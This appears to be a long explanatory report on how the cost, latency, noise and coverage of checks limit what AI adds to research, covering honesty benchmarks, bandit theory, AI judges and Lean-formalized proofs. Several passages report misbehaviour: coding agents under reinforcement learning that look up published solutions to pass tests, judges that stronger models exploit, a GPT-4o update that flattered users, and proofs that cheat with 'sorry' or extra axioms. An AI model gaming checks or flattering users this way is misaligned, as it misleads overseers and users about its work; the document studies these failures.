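# Cost, latency, noise and coverage: how the quality of a check limits what AI adds to research

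## What it means to check a research result, and the four ways checks differ

Most empirical research runs as a loop. Someone proposes a candidate, such as a drug, a proof, a piece of software or a way of training an AI system. A checker, which can be a human reviewer, a laboratory trial or a computer program, then scores it or decides whether to accept it, and the result guides the choice of the next candidate. AI systems now carry out large parts of this loop, and in some fields all of it. How much they speed up research depends heavily on the checker, because a field that can judge only ten candidates a year gains little from a thousand new ones a day.

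Many of the best-documented cases come from machine learning, where a few terms recur. *Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, for instance by not lying to them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Fine-tuning* means training a model further after it has learned from a large body of text, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. A *GPU-hour* is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) priced an hour on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.50.

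### What AI can add to the loop

Jaffe and Sherburn built a nearly pure version of the loop to measure how well AI models choose experiments. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports a score, which the first model uses to design the next experiment. A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Human experts worked on the same eight tasks under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed a little under half the experts' computing time to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, including wages.

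That result concerns better candidates. AI can also supply more candidates, and it can prepare each one faster by writing the code and setting up the experiment. Better candidates mean fewer checks wasted on hopeless ideas, whereas more candidates and faster preparation only lengthen the queue for checking. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), on using AI to design databases and similar systems, says that testing one design under different workloads and failures can take hours, and a whole campaign can take weeks. Testing takes just as long when an AI writes the design in five minutes.

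The verdict also has to be informative. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation scores from two models in a variant of four tasks, and the models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, though neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. Both models built their own substitute tests in almost every run. The older model mostly made its tests from part of its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

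### Cost, latency, noise and coverage

Suppose a team has invented a fine-tuning method that should make a language model more honest. The team could test the method by briefly fine-tuning an existing model and asking it 200 questions. It could also train a small model from start to finish with the method included, do the same with a full-sized model, or release the result and watch what happens over months of real use. The figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

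| Check | Cost | Latency | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-question test | $5 (2 GPU-hours) | An hour or two | Several points either way | Explicit lies in short answers |
| Small training run | $100 (40 GPU-hours) | Two days | Shifts with each retraining | More kinds of dishonesty, but in a small model |
| Full training run | $2.5 million (a million GPU-hours) | Two months | Unknown, since nobody pays for a second run | The model users will get, on whatever tests exist |
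| Real use | Staff time, and harm to users if the method fails | Months | Small once many people use the model | Nearly everything, except lies that no one notices |

*Cost* is the money, computing time or expert time that one check uses. *Latency* is the time between submitting a candidate and learning the verdict. The two often rise together, but a larger budget can pay for more checks without making each one faster. A team with $10,000 can compare a hundred variants in two days by running small training runs in parallel, but no budget lets it see in a week how users behave after three months. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about computing. Extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, whereas extra chips only make each batch of experiments larger. *VeriHarness* (2026), which presents an AI system that checks long professional documents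 and code, lists the method's cost and the waiting time it adds as separate limitations.

*Noise* is random variation in the verdict across repeated checks of the same candidate. The honesty score will change if the team repeats the fine-tuning with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices made during training) or draws new questions. A model that answers honestly on 70% of all such questions will score between about 64% and 76% on nineteen out of twenty sets of 200 questions. Fully mechanical checks are noisy too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct program can fail its tests because a software component is missing or an outside service is unavailable.

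Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but requires more checks. Good experimenters find out early how much noise there is. The strongest humans in the TasteVal transcripts measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models tested, rarely ran an experiment twice.

*Coverage* is how closely the verdict, once noise has averaged out, tracks everything that matters about the candidate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that most honesty tests measure factual knowledge instead. Its own test pressures a model to state something false, then asks neutral questions about the same fact to learn what the model believes, and counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with training compute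 (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A team that relied on a factual quiz could therefore mistake a better-informed model for a more honest one, and repeating the quiz would make the team more confident without correcting the mistake.

MASK also leaves out deception by omission, since it counts only explicit falsehoods, and its average can hide uneven progress. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an intervention on a model's internal signals that raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, with smaller gains on some scenarios, such as those about statistics. It is also uncertain how far the score carries over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' MASK scores with their success as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but deceived the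 other players about as well as the average model. Twelve models is a small sample, and lying in a game may be a different trait from lying to a user, but the paper was right not to present MASK as a predictor of success in the game.

Whether an error counts as noise or as a fault of coverage depends on what the team repeats. An unlucky choice of questions is noise if the team draws new questions each time, because the effect averages out. If the team keeps the same 200 questions for a year, their peculiarities never average out and become a fault of coverage.

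OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which good test results were misleading. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Before release, the company ran automated tests, had staff experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users for comparison with the old version. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead, and within three days of the start of the rollout the problem was plain. Enrolling ten times as many trial users would probably have made the wrong answer more precise, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like replies of this kind. The latency of real use as a check depends on how conspicuous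 the failure is, so a model that lied skilfully might go unnoticed for much longer.

### Wei's verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), is the best-known attempt to say which tasks suit AI. Wei observes that some answers are far easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to verify. Other answers are harder to check than to find. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

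Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

"Fast" refers to latency, and "scalable" refers mostly to cost, since a team that can pay for enough machines or reviewers can usually run its checks in parallel. The exceptions are checks that need something the team can't buy more of, such as a company's single population of users.

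Wei's definition of "low noise" doesn't distinguish between two unrelated reasons a verdict can correlate poorly with quality. Suppose two honesty tests both produce scores that correlate at 0.6 with how honest models really are. The first asks about all the right things, but its scores vary at random. The second gives the same score every time, but asks only about explicit lies. The two are equally noisy on Wei's definition. Averaging nine runs raises the first test's correlation to about 0.91 if the random errors are independent, but the second test's correlation stays at 0.6 however often it is repeated. The first test needs more runs and the second needs different questions, and the correlation alone doesn't show which fix a test needs. Narrow but repeatable checks are common. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of some 150 ways to check the behaviour of robots, finds that rule-based checks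 are cheap and repeatable, but that their strong guarantees hold only where the rule really represents the task.

A single correlation may be good enough for Wei's purpose, which is to predict what AI companies will find easy to train, but it is a poor guide for deciding how to improve a checker.

Two of Wei's properties, "objective truth" and "continuous reward", have no counterpart among the four dimensions. "Objective truth" requires people to agree on what matters, and coverage presupposes that agreement. If two researchers disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest, they will rate the coverage of the same test differently, and no measurement can resolve their disagreement. "Continuous reward" concerns how much a researcher can learn from a verdict. A pass-or-fail check can be cheap, quick, repeatable and correct without showing which of a thousand failures came closest to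 passing. Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail items produces a graded score, which is how a 200-question test works.

Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases. The cost of a single check doesn't include that work. Writing 200 good questions may take a month, but the team only has to do it once and can then test hundreds of variants at little further cost.

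Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show much about how well AI does on them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, is more useful evidence for research. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that encloses eleven hexagons of unit size. The whole aim is a better score on this one problem, which the check fully measures, and nobody needs the system to do well on other problems afterwards.

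### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team on training AI agents to write software, instead divides the quality of a check into three properties. *Scalability* is whether the check can be run at the scale of training, *faithfulness* is how much of what the user wanted it reflects, and *robustness* is whether it stays reliable on unusual or hostile inputs and against a model that is learning to score well on it. The paper argues that most existing checks have only two of these properties. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they test only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

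Scalability is close to cost, and faithfulness is close to coverage. The paper doesn't include latency or noise as criteria, although noise affected its experiments. When Qwen 3.7 Plus was used as a judge to pick the best of several programs, its results varied by about ten percentage points either way between repeated runs. Another experiment used an AI judge to decide whether a set of software tests matched its written instructions. Taking five votes instead of three raised the judge's F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but showing the judge worked examples and the correct solution raised it to 81.2. Neither change helped on an easier question, whether the instructions were clear.

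The four dimensions don't capture robustness, because they describe a checker at one moment, and its coverage can fall as a model trains against it. The Qwen Team trained coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Some agents learned to look up the published solution. They did this in 4% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training reinforced the habit. In later evaluations, 28.6% of attempts by an agent trained this way both passed the tests and set off a detector for such shortcuts. When the team penalised detected shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without setting off the detector rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures make the results look somewhat better than they were, since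 any attempt that passed by a shortcut the detector missed is counted as legitimate.

The honesty team faces the same problem even if its model never cheats. Each time the team keeps a variant because it scored well on the 200 questions, the team favours methods that suit those particular questions. After a thousand variants, a high score is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was at the start.

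## How each dimension changes the value of more and faster attempts

Suppose the honesty team gets an AI system that prepares each variant ten times faster, or one that proposes a thousand variants where the team used to think of ten. For each dimension of the checker, a short formula shows how much the team gains. The formulas leave out a lot, but most of the differences they show are too large for that to matter.

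### Latency

Say the team takes *h* hours to prepare a variant, then waits *L* hours for the verdict, and can't design the next variant until the verdict arrives. One cycle lasts *h* + *L* hours. If AI makes preparation *s* times faster, the cycle shortens to *h*/*s* + *L*, so the whole loop speeds up by a factor of

(*h* + *L*) / (*h*/*s* + *L*).

Even instant preparation can't push this above 1 + *h*/*L*. The table assumes ten hours of preparation, which AI cuts to one.

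| Wait for the verdict | Cycle before | Cycle after | Speed-up | Limit with instant preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 7.0 | 21 |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 11 hours | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 days | 250 hours | 241 hours | 1.04 | 1.04 |

With a ten-day wait, the team completes about 35 cycles a year without AI and 36 with it.

The team can start new variants while it waits, though. If it starts one every hour, then after the first ten days it will have 240 under test at any time and get a result every hour. But it pays for every test, and it designs each variant without knowing how the previous 240 turned out.

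Online learning theory usually measures the effect of that ignorance as *regret*, the amount by which a series of choices falls short of picking the single best option every time. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how delay affects regret. When each option has a fixed quality and its results vary only by chance, delay adds regret that depends on the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once. For the honesty team, this means at most 240 extra tests of each inferior method. That is a serious loss in a project of 500 tests, but a small one in a project of 50,000 if the list of methods is short. When the quality of the options can change arbitrarily over time, delay multiplies the regret instead. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of choices, 240 outstanding verdicts multiply its guaranteed limit by about 15.5.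 These are upper limits, and the paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could reduce them.

A team can also work in batches, as clinical trials do, and wait for all the verdicts from one batch before starting the next. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how many batches a trial of two treatments needs. With *T* patients in *M* batches, their policy keeps the worst-case regret to roughly *T* raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)), and they proved that no other *M*-batch policy can do much better. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to 464 with two batches, 193 with three, 136 with four and 116 with five, compared with 100 when updating after every patient. The batches have to grow quickly, so the last of three contains most of the patients. If the outcome is measured after six months, three batches would take a year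 and a half. A standard algorithm that updates more often could use up to 56 batches, which would take 28 years. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any number of treatments and shows that the number of batches needed still grows extremely slowly with the number of patients.

Both theories assume that all the options exist from the start, as they do when a team compares a list of known training methods. In that case, running tests in parallel recovers most of the value lost to latency. It recovers much less when each result suggests an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of. If a discovery takes twenty such steps, the team has to wait for twenty results in turn, however many tests it can run at once.

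### Cost

If each check costs *c*, a team with budget *B* can run *N* = *B*/*c* checks. Having more than *N* ideas helps only if the extra ideas are better, or if the team has a cheap way to tell which ones are better.

The gain from checking more candidates depends on how their quality is distributed. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the check is perfect. On average, the best of ten candidates will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it. Checking 100 times as many candidates therefore only about doubles the best candidate's advantage over the mean. If AI instead raised the average quality of candidates by one standard deviation, the best of ten would be 2.54 above the original mean, slightly better than the best of 100 without that improvement.

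Now suppose that one candidate in a thousand works and the rest are worthless. Ten checks have a 1% chance of finding a success, and a thousand have a 63% chance, so the budget matters a great deal here. Tuning a known training method probably resembles the first case, while searching for a counterexample to a conjecture is closer to the second.

Many fields have several things to discover, some much easier to find than others. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse an AI that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and retrains on them. They assume that the chance of making the *k*-th easiest discovery is inversely proportional to *k* to the power α, where α is greater than 1. The number of attempts needed for *D* different discoveries then grows as *D* to the power α. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts, and the total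 cost of checking rises just as fast if every attempt needs a check.

### Noise, coverage and the winner's curse

Checks are imperfect, so the candidate with the best score may not be the best candidate. Let *q* be a candidate's true quality, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *m* be its average score over infinitely many checks, scaled the same way. The correlation between *m* and *q*, written ρ, measures coverage. A single check returns *m* plus random noise with variance σ².

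*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in *m* rather than luck. For one check it is *R* = 1/(1 + σ²). Averaging *k* independent checks divides the noise variance by *k*, so reliability rises to 1/(1 + σ²/*k*). The correlation between the score and true quality is ρ√*R*. If all these quantities are normally distributed, a candidate that scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected true quality of ρ√*R* × *z*. The top score among *N* candidates lies on average *E*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean, where *E*(*N*) is the expected maximum from the cost example (1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for 100). So

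expected true quality of the winner = ρ × √*R* × *E*(*N*).

Suppose coverage is perfect (ρ = 1), the noise in one check is as large as the true spread between candidates (σ = 1), and the team can run 100 checks.

| Candidates | Checks of each | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Score divided by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 1.5 |
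| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.25 |

Checking 50 candidates twice works slightly better than the other two plans, but all three find almost equally good winners. The plans differ much more in how far the winning score overstates the winner's quality. A team that checks 100 candidates once will typically report a winner twice as good as it really is. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because the candidate with the top score was probably lucky as well as good. An automated researcher can make the curse worse by rerunning one candidate until that candidate gets a lucky score, as agents do in one of the later cases. The remedy is to check the winner again and report only the new score, which will average 1.77 in the first plan.

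Poor coverage is harder to overcome. If ρ is 0.6, every true quality in the table shrinks by 40%, and the best plan yields 1.10 instead of 1.84. With ten times the budget, the team's best plan is to check 250 to 350 candidates three or four times each. That yields about 1.5, less than a test with perfect coverage yields on the original budget. A fresh check of the winner doesn't reveal the problem.

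### Why the two kinds of error need separate treatment

The difference is starkest when a check simply accepts or rejects. Suppose 1% of candidates are right, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted candidates are right.

The team now runs a second check on everything that passed. If the errors are random and independent, only about 25 of the 495 wrong candidates pass again, and 80% of the accepted results are right. If the errors come from something the checker never measures, all 495 pass again and the share that is right stays at 17%.

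Most checkers make both random and repeatable errors. Suppose that 1% of wrong candidates always pass, and that the others pass at random often enough to bring the overall rate to 5%. After one check, 17% of the candidates that pass are still correct. A second check raises this to about 47%, but further checks can't raise it much above 50%. A team that stopped after the second check might expect a third to help as much.

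More attempts can't get round this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that generates *N* candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of submitting a right answer is then

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

which approaches *a*/*s* as *N* grows. In the example, *a* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.0595. Ten attempts succeed 7.7% of the time, 50 succeed 16.0% of the time, and 100 succeed 16.8% of the time, which is practically the maximum. Yet 100 attempts contain at least one right answer 63% of the time. The system usually has the answer and fails to pick it out.

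The limit also tightens as a field matures. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a "contamination trap", in which a fixed false acceptance rate becomes less tolerable as the easy discoveries run out. When only one candidate in a thousand is right, the checker in the example accepts about 50 wrong results for every right one. If an AI then trains on the accepted results, the errors can influence its later proposals too. Their result is a theorem about a simplified model, but the arithmetic applies to any search with a fixed false acceptance rate.

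### Evidence from repeated checks

Language models that judge other models' work provide the best evidence of how much of the error in real checkers is random, because researchers can run them many times at little cost.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at the same programming task. A single evaluation ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time, and averaging 16 evaluations raised this to 77.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 evaluations would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the judge's errors must recur from one evaluation to the next. Kwok and colleagues also split the judgement into three questions: whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each question alone was 75.2%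 to 76.4% accurate, and the three together were 78.3% accurate. Asking three different questions seems to help about as much as repeating one 16 times, though the test used only 200 attempts, too few to show that it helps more.

*VSTRESS*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), directly varies how much errors overlap. In a synthetic test with 35% of verdicts corrupted at random, taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right items and on wrong items) from 0.658 to 0.774. The gain shrank as the five verdicts shared more errors, and reached zero when the errors were identical. In practice, a second opinion from the same model added 0.013, one from a variant in the same model family added 0.046, and one from a model in another family added 0.091. The exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, but the ordering is what one would expect if related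 models make similar errors.

Repeating a check can help on one set of questions and not on another, even with the same judges. Iyengar compared one judgement with a majority of nine, drawn from a pool of eight language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using nine judgements raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed the mistake. Iyengar proves that, with many candidates, extra votes make accepted answers less trustworthy if and only if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, nine votes multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.052 for wrong answers and by 1.026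 for right ones. On GPQA, they cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter.

Software tests have the same weakness, although their results barely vary between runs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming exercises until their code passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made, because too much of their passing code was wrong. When they counted each wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. An exercise that takes a model many attempts is usually a hard one, so code that finally passes is more likely to have passed by luck. The models are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on their ability.

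Better models write fewer wrong programs, but the ones they do write are harder for weak tests to catch. Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' data for 17 models and found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A false acceptance rate measured on last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's.

Training tolerates random errors better. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming exercises, with software tests scoring several attempts at each. Each time an exercise came up, they reversed all of its scores with a fixed probability. Final performance stayed within about one point of normal with up to 20% of the scores reversed, and within about two points at 30%. It fell sharply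 from 40%. At 30%, seven updates in ten push the model in the right direction and three push it in the wrong one, which leaves on average 40% of the original push. That is enough to learn from because training averages the noise over thousands of attempts.

At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. More importantly, the experiment drew new errors each time, so it doesn't show that training tolerates a permanent blind spot. A further run suggests that it may not. When a small language model predicted the test results in place of the real tests, the trained model's true score peaked early at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the judge's scores kept rising. With the real tests, the peak was 0.90. This was a single run, and the researchers do not claim that the model had learned to exploit the judge, but the pattern is consistent with exploitation.

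### Trading one dimension for another

A team can often improve one dimension at the expense of another. Repeating a check reduces noise but raises cost, since halving the typical random error takes four times as many checks. If the team can choose its candidates in advance, it can also run tests in parallel, which reduces latency but raises cost.

A proxy, such as a short training run in place of a full one, saves money and usually time but loses coverage. The formula for the winner's quality shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a proxy costs a hundredth as much as a perfect check and has no noise. If a team can afford ten perfect checks, the winner's quality is 1.54. The same money buys 1,000 proxy checks, which raise the winner's quality to ρ × 3.24, so the proxy is better if ρ is above 0.48. If the team can afford 100 perfect checks, the proxy needs a ρ of at least 0.65, because extra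 checks add less when a team can already run many.

This calculation assumes that the team has enough ideas to fill 1,000 checks, which AI makes more plausible. It also assumes that the proxy is as informative about the highest-scoring candidates as about the rest, which can be badly wrong. Iyengar tested a score that combined many automatic judges. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen by the language-model judges. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judgement.

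Teams usually do best by combining a proxy with the real check. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the budget covers 20 perfect checks. Spending it all on perfect checks yields a winner at 1.87, and spending it all on 2,000 proxy checks yields one at 2.06. Running the proxy on 1,000 candidates and giving the ten that score highest a perfect check uses the same budget and yields a winner at about 2.85. The proxy only has to discard most of the bad candidates, because the perfect check then corrects many of its mistakes among those ten.

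*Successive halving* extends this idea to many rounds. The algorithm gives every candidate the same small budget, scores them all, discards the worst half and repeats with the survivors until one remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies this algorithm, which came from earlier work on noisy choices, to training runs. A larger budget meant more repeats of the same check in the earlier work, but it means longer training here.

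*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a worked schedule that keeps a third of the candidates after each round. It trains 81 candidates for one unit of time each, 27 for three units, nine for nine units, three for 27 units and the last for 81 units. Each round uses 81 units of computing time in total, so the whole search uses 405, as much as training five candidates in full. Training all 81 in full would use 6,561. But if each round starts training afresh, a team with enough computers to train all the candidates in parallel would wait 121 units for the search to finish, compared with 81 for training them all in full.

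The weak point is coverage in the early rounds. A method that starts slowly and finishes best may be eliminated in the first round, and repeating that round won't prevent this. Li and colleagues show that a team can safely separate two candidates once each one's early score is sure to differ from its own final score by less than half the gap between the two final scores. Candidates that start slowly or have similar final scores therefore need longer early rounds, but nobody knows in advance how long.

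The Hyperband algorithm runs several schedules as a hedge, from the aggressive one above to one that trains five candidates in full. When it was used to tune a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best schedule started with 27 candidates at three units each. On two of three larger image tasks, the most aggressive schedule beat every other method tested. Across all three, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than training randomly chosen candidates in full. Early scores were evidently a good guide in these tasks. A team would have to test whether they are as good a guide to other qualities, such as honesty.

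### Is there really only one dimension?

One could object that if money can buy less noise, shorter waits and better tests, perhaps the only important property of a checker is the price of a reliable verdict.

Noise can be converted into cost. When noise is as large as the true spread, reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes nine checks, so a $5 test with that much noise is equivalent to a $45 test with a reliability of 0.9. Economists could reasonably put a price on waiting as well. A single figure combining cost, noise and waiting time would be useful for ranking fields by how hard their results are to check.

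A single price that combined a check's cost and latency would be much less useful for predicting what AI adds than separate figures for each. Suppose two checkers each deliver a reliable verdict for $1,000, one in half an hour and the other in ten days. An AI that cuts preparation from ten hours to one speeds up a step-by-step project sevenfold with the first checker and by 4% with the second. Adding a charge for waiting would raise the second checker's price, but that price wouldn't show that faster preparation barely speeds up the project.

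The price also would not show how to divide a budget. Iyengar compared fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always buying the most judgements, across several benchmarks and kinds of checker. Each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best plan in at least one setting. A method that first measured the checker's errors on a small sample of candidates with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best plan in every setting.

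A team can't always get that sample of known answers, and this is the most serious problem with a single price. The team can estimate noise by running the same check twice, but to estimate coverage it needs a better check for at least a few candidates. Without one, it can't work out what a reliable verdict costs, and a checker that keeps making the same mistake will look cheap and reliable.

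## Computer-checked proofs: a cheap, fast and exact check of a formal statement

Mathematicians can check a proof with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and almost never accepts a wrong one. All the cases below use one called Lean. False acceptances limit how much repeated attempts can help, and a checker like this removes that limit. If 1% of candidates are right and only those pass, 500 attempts yield a right answer 99% of the time.

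### How Lean checks a proof

Someone first states the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. A person or an AI then writes the proof. Most authors use *tactics*, short commands that make Lean fill in routine steps. Lean expands the result into a *proof term*, in which every inference is explicit. A small core program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a simple example, 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel evaluates both sides, gets the same number and accepts the proof.

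Only the kernel has to be reliable. A tactic may contain bugs and an AI may be guessing, but the kernel rejects a faulty proof term at the last step. Checking the same file gives the same result every time, so the check has no noise, and checking a short proof takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

Checking very large proofs takes more computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes trying to compile a proof of 13 million lines. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and the job needed a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even that costs little compared with writing such a proof.

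An author can also cheat, or leave gaps by accident. Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can declare an axiom that assumes the hard part. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks for these problems. One command lists every axiom that a proof relies on, and there should be none beyond Lean's three standard ones. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool runs the submitted code in isolation, rechecks the proof with the kernel and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, which seems right, given how readily coding agents learn to exploit their tests.

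The kernel can have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that affected soundness, the guarantee that only valid proofs pass. Such a bug would produce the same wrong verdict every time, so checking the proof again wouldn't help. A second, independently written kernel might catch it, but comparator used only the official kernel when the manual was written.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

To *formalize* a proof is to rewrite it in a language like Lean. This is slow for people because a formal proof has to include every step that a human reader would fill in without thinking. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), fifteen people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is one part of the classification discussed below.

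Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. In August 2026, Anthropic formalized a simplified version of the repaired proof in 11 days, using dozens of agents running an internal version of its model Claude. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Mathlib contains, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

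The run produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. Anthropic describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which cost customers $50 per million output tokens according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At that price, the output would have cost about $300,000. This is a rough estimate because it excludes the text the agents read, and Anthropic doesn't pay its own list price.

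The first attempts stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, not because of Lean. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps how theorem statements depend on one another. It also stores each statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a theorem while another is still proving it. The work therefore divides well among many agents, unlike a discovery in which each experiment has to wait for the previous one's result. It also helped that Wiles had already found the proof, since a search for a new one may be much harder to divide.

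*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents using an early version of a newer model reproduced the formalization. The run took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about nine times as fast as the first run, though some of the gain presumably came from the better model.

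### The finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks unchanged. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long.

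Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. People seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat run. The project page (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*) lists 31 human contributors.

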